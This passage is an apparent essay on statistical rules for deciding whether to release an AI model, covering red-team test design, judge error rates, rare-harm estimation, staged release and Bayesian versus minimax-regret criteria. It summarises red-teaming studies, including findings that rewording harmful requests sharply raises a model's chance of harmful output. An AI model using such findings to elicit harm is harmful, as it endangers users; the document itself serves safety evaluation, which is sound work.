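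A decision-maker could also estimate the range of possible harm rates and act as if that range were correct. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, show that this "plug-in" rule can be suboptimal even in large samples. They recommend calculating each action's maximum regret at many plausible values of the estimated quantities, averaging the results, and choosing the action with the lowest average. They applied this method to 14 trials of job-training programmes to decide whether to offer training to young people in Germany, and for some groups its recommendation differed from the plug-in rule's.

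The two methods differ when the limits depend on the highest or lowest of several estimates. Suppose a developer has two test suites, each with a measured harm rate of 0.002 and a standard error of 0.0005, and assumes that the harm rate in use exceeds each suite's true rate by at most 0.001. The upper limit is then the lower of the two true rates plus 0.001. Plugging in the estimates gives 0.003. Averaging the limit over the sampling errors gives about 0.0027, because the two true rates probably differ and the limit depends on the lower one.

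### Tests that repeat one another

When red-team prompts come in families, such as rewordings of the same request, statisticians measure the loss of information by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tests in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten tests per family and a correlation of 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 1.9, so 100 tests estimate the harm rate about as precisely as 53 independent ones. With 25 per family it is 3.4, and 100 tests are worth 29.

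Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula is only an approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which harm rates vary from family to family. The two methods give noticeably different probabilities that no test finds harm. A billing model with a harm rate of 0.011 passes all 100 tests 33% of the time if the tests are independent. If the tests instead come in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, it passes them all 46% of the time under the beta-binomial model, while the approximation gives 56%.

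The clustering raises the maximum regret of the point-estimate rule from 0.0033 to about 0.0049. Rebalancing the two mistakes lowers the probability of release after a sample with no failures from 0.23 to 0.17, and gives a maximum regret of 0.00083. A developer that ignores the clustering will release the model too often under either rule.

An expert who chooses each prompt based on the model's last reply is a more extreme case. Kaur argues that the whole campaign is one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts, because the prompts are neither independent nor alike. To get a second trial, the developer has to start again with another operator who knows nothing about the first attempt. Counting every prompt would make a campaign that failed to break the model look like 100 successful trials for the model instead of one.

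A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it usually succeeds against unacceptable models and usually fails against acceptable ones. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that finds harm in 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds no harm in a model, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall by a factor of nine. Matching this would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.001. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its result is not evidence of whether a model is acceptable.

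We can apply these figures to the release decision by supposing that the billing model's harm rate is either 0.0001 or 0.011. The best rule without tests has a maximum regret of 0.00083. A hundred independent tests lower it to 0.00071, and one of Kaur's effective campaigns lowers it to 0.0005. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of bad models and 85% of good ones lowers it only to 0.00079.

But the developer has to know both success rates, which the point-estimate rule does not use. The developer can estimate the first by running the campaign on a model it knows to be harmful. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

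The unit of counting also matters when a model answers the same prompt several times. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Those 4 prompts were 1.2% of the total, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. As Kaur notes, the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the share of harmful responses could have been anywhere from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640).

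Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one to compare with p*. A developer with a tolerable rate of 0.5% would withhold the model if it used the rate per prompt, but might release it if it knew the rate per response.

### Mistakes by the judge

Someone, or more often another AI model, has to decide whether each response is harmful. Suppose this judge flags a share s of harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones. The share of responses it flags is then

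s × p + f × (1 − p).

If the judge catches every harm but wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag a harmless billing model's responses at about ten times the tolerable rate. Running more tests then makes the point-estimate rule more likely to withhold the model. With 1,000 tests, a harmless model gets ten flags on average, and the rule withholds it more than 99.9% of the time. The rule's maximum regret is then 0.001, up from 0.00043 with a perfect judge and the same as always withholding the model.

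With 100 tests, the same mistakes improve the point-estimate rule. Without them, the rule releases too many bad models. False flags make it release fewer models of every kind, which lowers its maximum regret from 0.0033 to 0.0012.

If the developer knows the false-positive rate, false flags need not raise the maximum regret of the minimax-regret rule at this sample size. A 1% false-positive rate multiplies the chance of an unflagged sample by 0.99^100, or 0.37, at every harm rate. The developer can compensate by releasing the model with probability 0.63 instead of 0.23 after an unflagged sample. The chance of release at each harm rate, and therefore the maximum regret, is then the same as with a perfect judge. This works for false-positive rates up to about 1.45%, where the release probability reaches 1.

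With larger samples, the developer can correct for false positives by releasing the model when the judge flags at most 1.1% of responses, the share expected from a model at the tolerable rate. But it still needs more tests, because it has to detect a difference of 0.001 on top of a false-positive rate ten times as large. Reducing maximum regret to about 5% of p* takes about 130,000 tests instead of 11,600.

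The correction also requires an accurate figure for f. Suppose the developer knows only that f is between 0.9% and 1.1%, and the judge flags 1.1% of responses in a very large sample. The harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.002, so it is again only partially identified. The rule in Proposition 2 is then to release with probability one half, which gives a maximum regret of 0.0005.

Having people read the flagged responses is usually easier. A thousand tests of a harmless model would give them about ten to read. If the readers are right, this removes the false positives, but it does not catch the harms that the judge missed. If the judge misses half of all harms, finding none in 100 tests provides about as much evidence as finding none in 50 tests with a perfect judge.

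*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these errors can be. The researchers ran eight automated judges on the same responses from two of Meta's Llama models. For one type of attack, one researcher labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and found 48 harmful. The table gives the errors of four of the judges, measured against those labels.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, of 48 | Harmless responses flagged, of 992 | False-positive rate |
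|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 4.5% |

Even the lowest false-positive rate is six times the billing model's tolerable harm rate. The rates might be lower for conversations about bills, since they were measured only on responses to attacks with harmful requests. OpenAI Moderation, for example, flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs.

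The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. According to the human labels, the attack succeeded about equally often against both models (4.2% and 5.0%). The HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer one, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The success rate also depends on the scoring cut-off. One judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, but 1.3% when only scores of 5 did.

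Some of these disagreements come from different definitions rather than errors. Some judges count anything that isn't a refusal, and others count only output that could plausibly cause harm. Either definition can work in the release decision, but the developer has to set L for the event that its judge counts. If it applies the loss from a real disclosure to every response that isn't a refusal, it will withhold too many models. Published studies often leave the definition unclear. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

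### Harms too rare for ordinary sampling

Some harms are so rare that a developer would need millions of ordinary tests to see one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of such harms by importance sampling. They sample responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe version. They make the unsafe version by activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it writes.

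For example, suppose the unsafe version writes a certain harmful response 20% of the time and the original writes it once in 10,000 times. Each time the unsafe version writes the response, it counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005 of a harm. In 100 samples, this happens about 20 times, for a total of 0.01 harms. Dividing by the 100 samples gives an estimated rate of one in 10,000 for the original. A hundred samples from the original model would almost certainly not have included the response.

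To see how much harm goes undetected when a test checks only one response per request, Angell and colleagues first sampled 10,000 responses from each of five small models to each of 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled responses was harmful for 74%. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate harmful-response probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

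They also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. The rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For a question to Llama-3.1-8B about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people ask the same thing in different words.

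The method adds less to a release decision when harm is concentrated in a few rare phrasings. Suppose one phrasing in 500 leads to harm half the time and the rest are harmless, so the overall rate is 0.001. If the developer draws 100 requests from real use and samples one response to each, it will see no harm 90% of the time. Even if it could measure each request's probability of harm exactly, it would still find nothing 82% of the time, because the sample would contain none of the bad phrasings. If every request had about the same harm rate, measuring even one exactly would settle the decision.

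A developer that does have a representative sample of requests can still use the point-estimate rule, by averaging the estimates and comparing the result with p*. The minimax-regret rule needs a new calculation, because the data are now weighted estimates instead of counts. In large samples, where the estimate is roughly normal and its standard error changes little near p*, both rules compare the estimate with p*, and the maximum regret is about 0.17 standard errors.

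Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to forecast the worst request the model will receive. If a share F of requests has a probability of harm no higher than some limit, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^n. With 1% of requests above the limit, this is 63% for 100 requests. The forecasts were accurate on reworded requests that the researchers had held back. But the new requests came from the same set as the old ones, and the researchers leave estimating harm in realistic everyday use to future work. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but an outside tester may not.

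## Can the developer release in part, or test further, instead of choosing now?

The developer can release the model in part before choosing if it can withdraw the model later and each use adds only its own small share of the harm. Suppose the company with the billing model expects a million conversations. After 100 clean tests, it could use the model for 11,600 of them, count the disclosures and then decide about the rest. Its maximum regret would be below $50,000 in total, compared with about $384,000 if it drew a random number after the tests and stuck to the result.

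### Releasing to 23% of users

Under the minimax-regret rule, the company releases the model with probability 0.23 after 100 clean tests. Instead of drawing a random number to decide, it could give the model to a random 23% of its customers and leave the rest with human staff. If harm is proportional to use, both plans have the same expected regret at every harm rate, so both are minimax-regret rules. Manski and Tetenov define their rules as the share of patients who receive the innovation.

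The two plans differ in how much the outcome varies. If the harm rate is 0.011, the draw has a 23% chance of costing the company about $4.9 million and otherwise costs nothing, while partial release costs about $1.1 million for certain. If the model is harmless, the draw has a 77% chance of forgoing $500,000 in savings, while partial release forgoes $385,000 for certain.

Partial release also always produces evidence, whereas a draw that ends in withholding produces none. The evidence comes from real use, so it avoids many of the problems with red-team tests. The company needs far less than 23% of its conversations to learn enough. With 11,600 of them, the point-estimate rule has a maximum regret of about 5.5% of p*, or at most $27,000 over the remaining conversations. The trial has an expected loss of at most $19,000, because a very harmful model would probably have failed the 100 tests.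 There is also a small chance that the tests find a harm in a good model and the company never starts the trial, which adds at most $12,000.

These figures hold only if the company notices every disclosure. If customers report only half of them, a model with nearly twice the tolerable harm rate will look tolerable. The trial customers also have to resemble the other customers, so a company that starts with its most trusted customers learns less about the rest.

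Partial release doesn't work for a model with published weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on, and the company can't take them back, so a release to 23% of users soon becomes a release to everyone.

It also fails if a single misuse can cause the whole loss. Suppose a million people would have access, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once. Full release makes the catastrophe almost certain. Releasing to 23% of them provides 23% of the benefit but still leaves a 90% chance of catastrophe. Drawing a number to decide, with a 23% chance of full release, gives the same expected benefit with only a 23% chance of catastrophe. The draw is therefore better than partial release, although withholding the model may be better than either.

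### How much a small release can teach

Economists who model AI adoption disagree about whether to start small, mostly because they make different assumptions about learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models two periods, in which the technology is either harmful or harmless. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals that period's adoption as a share of full adoption. Under this assumption, if society can reverse adoption, the best choice in the first period is to adopt either fully or not at all.

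In this model, it can be right to adopt a technology that looks slightly too risky. Suppose the billing model is either harmless or has a harm rate of 0.011. If the company would learn nothing from release, it should release the billing model if the probability of the 0.011 rate is below about 9%. If full release would reveal the true rate after one period, and a second period of about equal importance follows, the limit rises to about 17%.

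The all-or-nothing result assumes that learning is proportional to adoption. That assumption fails for the billing model, because the company could learn most of what it needs to know from about 1% of the conversations. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that the first users provide more information than later ones. In its model, a limited release is valuable when uncertainty is high and the developer can reverse the release. The paper also finds that developers will choose the wrong amount of testing if they don't bear the harm to other people. It proposes that a regulator decide whether to require a limited release and then whether to allow a wider one.

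Gans finds that partial adoption can be best if adoption is irreversible, because any harm continues after society discovers it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also recommend gradual adoption. In their model, as Gans describes it, society learns about the risks simply by waiting, so there is less reason to hurry.

Manski (2007) proposes something similar for medicines in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*. The share of patients who receive a new treatment would change as evidence accumulates. A regulator would allow limited sales of a new drug while long-term trials continue, and more as the evidence got stronger.

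Software companies already release updates in stages. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) gives an algorithm that uses the results so far to set the next release percentage, while limiting the probability that losses use up a fixed budget. A $50,000 budget would cover 100 disclosures for the billing company. If the harm rate were 0.011, a first stage of 5,000 conversations would produce about 55 disclosures, so it would be very unlikely to exhaust the budget.

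### Risk aversion and partial release

A developer may prefer partial release even if it learns nothing from the release. Manski and Tetenov's risk-averse planner prefers a sure, moderate loss to a gamble with the same average loss, so it would rather release to 23% of users than take a 23% chance of releasing to all of them.

They also show that such a planner, if it has a prior, withholds the model from everyone when the expected harm rate, given the data, is at or above the tolerable rate. Otherwise, it releases the model to some or all users. Suppose the billing company has $6 million, its welfare is the logarithm of its money, and after testing it puts a 5% probability on a harm rate of 0.011 and 95% on a harmless model. It should use the model for 55% of the million conversations. If it had more than about $11 million, it should use the model for all of them.

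Manski and Tetenov show that a planner without a prior may never move everyone to the innovation, but this result requires welfare to fall without limit as the success rate x approaches zero. If welfare is −1/x^K, for example, the minimax-regret rule never gives everyone the innovation after fewer than K successes, however large the trial. As the true success rate approaches zero, the loss from giving everyone the innovation grows faster than the probability of seeing those few successes shrinks. Giving everyone the innovation after so few successes therefore has no upper limit on its expected regret, while always using the standard treatment has a finite maximum regret.

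This result has little bearing on the billing model. If all 100 tests find no harm, they count as 100 successes. The result would then rule out full release only if K were above 100 and the planner also took seriously a harm rate close to 1, where welfare falls sharply.

*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, by Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, gives another reason for partial release. It uses squared regret, whose average equals the square of the expected regret plus the variance of regret, so it also penalizes rules whose regret varies. In their example, a treatment has 100 successes and 99 failures, where a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and the standard treatment 0. A planner who follows the average outcome treats everyone, but would treat no one if one success had been a failure. The squared-regret rule treats 54% of the population, or 46% after that change.

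They derive the rule for an estimate that is normally distributed with a known variance. If the estimate favours the treatment by y standard errors, the share to treat is

e^(2.46y) / (1 + e^(2.46y)).

With 100,000 tests of the billing model, the standard error near the tolerable rate is about 0.0001. The company would release to 92% of customers if it observed 90 harms, 50% if it observed 100, and 8% if it observed 110.

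The normal formula doesn't work with 100 tests, but we can solve the problem directly. Suppose the company releases to a share z of customers after a clean sheet and to none otherwise. A harmless model has a squared regret of [(1 − z)p*]². For a model that it should withhold, the average squared regret is

z² × (p − p*)² × (1 − p)^100,

which is largest at a harm rate of about 0.021. The two are equal when z is about 0.13. The company would therefore release to 13% of customers instead of 23%, and its maximum expected regret would rise from 38 to 44 cents a conversation.

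### Testing until the score is high enough

The company can also postpone the decision and run more tests, which costs money. Adusumilli (2025), in *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling*, derives a minimax-regret rule for this, counting the cost of testing as part of regret. The decision-maker compares two treatments with unknown average outcomes, known variances and the same constant cost per observation. The theory treats evidence as arriving continuously, in small normally distributed steps. The rule is as follows:

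1. Divide the observations between the treatments in proportion to the standard deviations of their outcomes.
2. After each observation, multiply the difference between the two averages by the total number of observations.
3. Stop when this score, ignoring its sign, reaches a fixed threshold.
4. Choose the treatment with the higher average.

The threshold is higher when outcomes vary more and lower when observations cost more. It doesn't change during the experiment, because the worst case for the decision-maker is a pair of treatments that differ by a particular amount in an unknown direction. In that case, a near tie after many observations is just bad luck, so the decision-maker should continue. Someone with a normal prior would take the near tie as a sign that the treatments are almost equally good, and would stop.

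Adusumilli's rule chooses the wrong treatment about 23% of the time in the worst case. On average, it uses 40% fewer observations than a fixed sample would need to do as well.

For the release decision, the value of withholding is already known, so the company runs all the tests on the model. Suppose a test costs $1 and the company expects a million conversations. The score is what the tested conversations would have been worth, at 50 cents per test minus $500 per harm. The company releases the model if the score reaches about $1,690, which takes about 3,400 tests with no harms and another 1,000 tests for each harm. It withholds the model if the score falls to about −$1,690, for example when four harms turn up in the first 620 tests. In the worst case, the company needs about 10,000 tests on average to decide.

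More use justifies more testing, but not in proportion. If the company expected eight million conversations, it would run about four times as many tests. The cost per test should also include the savings the company loses while customers wait for the model.

These numbers are rough because the theory doesn't fit rare harms well. One harm moves the score by $500, nearly a third of the way to the threshold, so the score doesn't move in small steps. The variance is also unknown, since it depends on the harm rate. Adusumilli suggests estimating it from an initial sample, and at least 50 observations are enough in a simulation of website exit rates around 40%. But if a billing model causes harm at the tolerable rate, 50 tests will find no harm 95% of the time. The estimated variance and the threshold are then both zero, so the company releases the model at once, making the same mistake as if it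 had applied the point-estimate rule to a sample with no harms.

### Looking at the results more than once

Many developers run some tests, look at the results and then decide whether to run more, without fixing a stopping rule. This invalidates ordinary error rates, which assume a single look at a sample of fixed size. Suppose the company requires 2,995 clean tests, which a model at exactly the tolerable rate passes 5% of the time. If the company starts again whenever it finds a harm, the same model has a 64% chance of passing within 20 attempts. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

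Anytime-valid methods avoid this by treating the tests as a series of bets. The company starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the harm rate is 0.0002 rather than the tolerable limit of 0.001. Each clean test multiplies the stake by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008, and each harm multiplies it by 0.2. If the model's true rate is 0.001 or more, the stake can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. A company that releases only once the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of releasing such a model, even if it checks the stake after every test and stops for any reason.

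The table compares this with Adusumilli's rule and a 95% confidence bound on a fixed-size sample. For each, it gives the approximate number of tests the company needs before it can release the billing model.

| Harms found | Adusumilli's rule, at $1 a test | Betting, looking at any time | 95% bound, one look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,380 | 3,740 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4,380 | 5,750 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 5,380 | 7,770 | 6,290 |

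Protection that allows for checking the results at any time requires about 750 extra tests when no harms have been found and about 1,000 when one has. A developer that minimises maximum regret doesn't need this protection if it fixes its stopping rule in advance, because the regret calculation already accounts for every check. The protection is more useful to a regulator, who can't be sure that the developer kept to its plan.

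Zhou and colleagues use these bets for audits in which the auditor picks each case based on earlier results. Cases picked this way can't measure the average harm rate, so the researchers test two other claims. The first is that the model performs well enough on every group of inputs above a certain size, and rejecting it means the model has failed. The second is that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a fixed number of tests, and rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit.

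A pass shows that the model is reliable across all such groups only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group that exists. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, testers who followed a fixed plan often missed the failures, and the model passed. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no anytime-valid test of reliability across all such groups is useful before the budget runs out, so an audit can find a failure early but can't pass a model early.

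Some of their audits reached a conclusion after about 20 cases, but those audits tested for common failures in groups that made up at least 5% of inputs. Twenty ordinary tests of a billing model with a harm rate of 0.011 find no harm 80% of the time. A failed audit doesn't necessarily mean the developer should withhold the model. If 5% of requests have a harm rate of 0.01 and the rest are harmless, the overall rate is 0.0005, which is half the tolerable rate.

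### Releasing to defenders first

The order in which people get access can matter even if the developer knows exactly what the model can do. A model that finds security flaws helps software companies fix them and attackers exploit them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a laboratory that can release such a model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers.

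In their model, a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to build an exploit, either by finding the flaw or by studying the patch. Each step succeeds with some probability per week, and a better AI model raises that probability. The laboratory weighs the damage from attacks against a weekly cost of delay.

When attackers and defenders share the same model, improving it from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changes the defender's welfare. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best policy gives defenders a 24-week head start, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues vary the models' abilities within their margins of uncertainty, some head start is best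 in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

The case for giving defenders some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks in particular. Landolt and colleagues have no data on the cost of delay, so they test a range of values and choose one for their main result. If there is one flaw to fix instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 weeks. Five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from published benchmarks. Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers can't get early access to the AI model or use a rival model of equal ability. Either would shorten the defenders' lead, while the laboratory would still bear the cost of the delay.

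In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release. Landolt and colleagues see the project as giving defenders a head start, while Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as a way to learn about the model's risks. A release can serve both purposes, but defenders' use is poor evidence about the harm rate after public release. If attackers account for most of the harm, a trial without them could record no harm however long it ran.

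## Is worst-case regret the right thing to minimise?

Minimising worst-case regret makes sense for a developer that has no prior it could defend and can commit to a rule before testing. A developer with good records of similar models can often do better by using those records to form a prior. In an example below, the billing company gains an average of 25 cents a conversation this way, compared with 6 cents under the minimax-regret rule. But it could lose far more if the records are misleading.

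### Planning for the worst outcome

Under maximin, a developer that treats every harm rate as possible always withholds the billing model, because any rule that sometimes leads to release could lose money. A model with a harm rate of 0.002 could pass a million tests without a harm, although the probability has 869 zeros after the decimal point. Because that probability isn't zero, maximin requires withholding the model even after a million clean tests.

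Savage made this objection in 1951. Manski recounts that Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" because it can leave people acting as if they knew nothing, however much relevant evidence they collect. Stoye explains that maximin guards against states where outcomes are very bad, even if the decision hardly affects them, while minimax regret guards against states where the decision matters a lot.

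Minimax regret is also cautious about ruinous losses, where maximin's caution seems appropriate. If one harm would cost $1 billion instead of $500, the tolerable rate falls to one in two billion. After 100 clean tests, the minimax-regret rule would then release the model with a probability of about one in seven million. If no benefit could make up for the harm, the tolerable rate is zero and withholding has no regret at any harm rate, so both criteria lead to withholding. They differ over harms that cost $500, where maximin is much harder to defend.

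Maximin also depends on withholding being safe. Suppose the company can't rule out that its human staff disclose someone's details in every conversation. The worst outcome is then the same whatever the company does, so every rule satisfies maximin. Guggenberger and colleagues point out this problem for choices between two treatments with unknown outcomes.

### Using a prior

A Bayesian developer starts with a prior over harm rates, updates it with the test results, and releases the model if its average harm rate is then at most p*. With a common family of priors, called beta priors, the developer acts as if it had already seen a harms in m earlier tests. After k harms in n new tests, the average harm rate is

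(a + k)/(m + n).

The uniform prior, which treats all harm rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a = 1 and m = 2. With p* at 0.001, release is then justified after at least 998 tests if none of them finds harm. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, has a = ½ and m = 1, and needs only 499.

Neither default prior is a believable opinion about the billing model. Before any tests, the uniform prior puts a 99.9% probability on an intolerable harm rate, and the Jeffreys prior puts the probability at 98%. Under the uniform prior, a single extra test can also change the decision. With 997 tests, the developer always withholds the model, so its maximum regret is 0.001. With 998, it releases the model if no test finds harm, and its maximum regret falls to 0.0002.

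Real prior knowledge is more useful. Suppose the company has long records of similar models and treats them as equivalent to seeing one harm in 2,000 tests of the new model. The expected harm rate before testing is then 0.0005, so the company would release the model even without tests. After 100 tests, the expected rate is 0.00048 with no harms, 0.00095 with one and 0.0014 with two, so the company releases the model if the tests produce at most one harm.

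The table compares the criteria for the billing model with 100 tests. The last column gives the average gain per conversation over withholding, assuming the prior based on the records is right.

| Criterion | When the developer releases | Maximum regret | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | never | 0.001 | 0 |
| Bayes, uniform prior | never | 0.001 | 0 |
| Bayes, prior from records | after no harms or one | 0.0079 | 25 cents |
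| Point-estimate rule | after no harms | 0.0033 | 25 cents |
| Minimax regret | with probability 0.23 after no harms | 0.00077 | 6 cents |

Minimax regret gives up three quarters of the available gain if the records are a good guide, but a company that relies on them could lose up to $4 a conversation if they aren't. Releasing after one harm, not just after none, adds a tenth of a cent to the average gain but more than doubles the maximum regret. A company with some doubts about its records could therefore release only when the sample shows no harms, at almost no cost.

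Kaur gives a simpler Bayesian rule for someone who considers only two harm rates, one acceptable and one unacceptable. Divide the probability of a clean sheet at the unacceptable rate by its probability at the acceptable rate. After a clean sheet, release the model if the result is at most

1/(loss ratio × prior odds).

The loss ratio is the loss from releasing an unacceptable model divided by the loss from delaying an acceptable one, and the prior odds are the odds, before testing, that the model is unacceptable. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, so the threshold is 0.01. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate, meeting this threshold takes 915 clean tests when the unacceptable rate is 0.01 and 9,204 when it is 0.001.

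A developer that has already put a value on harm can't choose the loss ratio freely. Suppose the billing model's harm rate is either 0.002 or 0.0005. A wrong release then loses 0.001 per use and a wrong withholding loses 0.0005, so the ratio is 2. If the developer starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely, it needs 462 clean tests before release. If it starts with a 75% probability that the rate is 0.002, it needs about 1,200, and if it starts with 25%, it can release the model without testing.

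### The case for Bayes, and Manski's reply

The main theoretical argument for the Bayesian approach is coherence. Under fairly general conditions, the plan that looks best before testing includes the action that looks best after any result, so the developer never has a reason to abandon its own rule.

The statistician James Berger goes further and argues that a decision should depend only on the observed data. He calls it "bizarre" to judge a decision by averaging over samples that might have turned up instead. Manski replies that a developer has to choose how many tests to run before it sees any results, so it has to consider results that might occur. Berger accepts this for the design of experiments. A Bayesian can also choose the number of tests by using the prior to average over the possible results.

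Manski's other, more damaging reply is that the Bayesian approach requires a credible prior, which many decision-makers don't have. Bayesians have proposed default priors for such cases, but they disagree on which to use, and the choice affects the decision. For the billing model, switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior halves the number of clean tests required. Wald recommended minimax solutions for decision-makers without a prior. Manski shares Wald's concern about missing priors but prefers to minimise maximum regret.

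How much this reply matters depends on how much evidence the developer has for a prior. A company releasing the twentieth version of a billing assistant has some, while a company releasing the first model with a new ability has little. A regulator with a different prior also has no reason to accept a decision based on the company's.

### An option that nobody chooses

Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the decision even if nobody chooses the new one. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model, and the payoffs in millions of dollars depend on whether the model is safe. The company then considers another option, a restricted programme in which security researchers study the model. The programme is expensive, but it pays off if the model is unsafe.

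| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Release | 6 | −5 |
| Restricted programme | −4 | 3 |

With only the first two options, withholding has a maximum regret of 6, because the company misses a gain of 6 if the model is safe. Releasing has a maximum regret of 5, so the company releases the model.

The programme raises the best possible payoff for an unsafe model from 0 to 3. The regret from releasing an unsafe model is now 8, while the maximum regret from withholding is still 6. The programme has a maximum regret of 10, because it would lose 4 on a safe model when the company could have gained 6. The company therefore withholds the model, although it preferred to release it before the programme was an option.

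This assumes that the company can't randomise. If it can, having the programme as an option lowers the probability of release from 6/11 to 3/11, even though the company still never uses it. Randomising makes the change less abrupt but doesn't remove it.

The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious flaw in 1954. It violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option shouldn't change the ranking of the others. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that such violations are very widespread under minimax regret. Maximin avoids them because adding or removing an option doesn't affect the order of the rest, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains. In the example, maximin leads to withholding the model with or without the programme. A Bayesian who considers a safe and an unsafe model equally likely releases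 it in both cases.

Manski cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that one can't judge a decision by such a principle without considering its context. He adds that the violation never means having to choose a dominated option, one that is no better than some alternative in any state and worse in at least one. That is true of the example, but it settles little because neither releasing nor withholding is dominated.

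A better defence is that the programme changes what the company can lose. If the company can really run it, releasing an unsafe model means giving up a payoff of 3 as well as losing 5. The objection is more serious when someone can manipulate the list of options. A manager who wants the model withheld could propose a programme that the company would never run.

This kind of manipulation is limited, because adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones only if the new option is better than all of them in some state. The developer therefore only has to check whether it could really carry out the options that would be best in some state.

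### Keeping to the rule after the tests

Suppose the developer runs 100 tests of the billing model, finds no harm, and then applies minimax regret to the harm rates that are still possible. This result strictly rules out only a rate of 1, because a model with any lower rate could have passed every test. The range of possible rates is practically unchanged, so the developer releases the model with probability 0.001, the same as if it had run no tests. If it had chosen its minimax-regret rule before testing, it would have released the model with probability 0.23.

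This is called dynamic inconsistency, because the best plan before seeing the data differs from the choice that the same criterion recommends afterwards. Lim and Park show that the problem is general. If every state could have produced the data, updating every possible prior gives every possible belief again, so the decision-maker learns nothing. Stoye notes that maximin has the same problem, and suggests that it is then sensible not to update.

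The developer can avoid the problem by committing to its rule, but the rule may then require a choice the developer finds hard to accept. Lim and Park discuss an example that Stoye first raised. In a trial that assigns patients to treatments by coin toss, 550 of 1,000 patients recover with treatment A and 99 of 100 recover with treatment B. The minimax-regret rule for such trials counts each treatment's failures as successes for the other, so A beats B by 551 to 549. The rule therefore selects A, with a 55% recovery rate, over B, with 99%.

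Lim and Park prove that any least favourable prior supporting this choice must put all its probability on treatments that differ by about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about two.

Fair coins would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. But in Lim and Park's simulations of trials with 1,000 patients, the rule can still reject a treatment that an ordinary significance test would accept. This happens most often when success rates are close to 0 or 1, as they are when two models both rarely do harm. The rule for a single model doesn't have this oddity, since it always treats fewer harms as better evidence. The belief that would justify it after a sample with no harms, a 9% chance that the harm rate is 0.011, isn't absurd.

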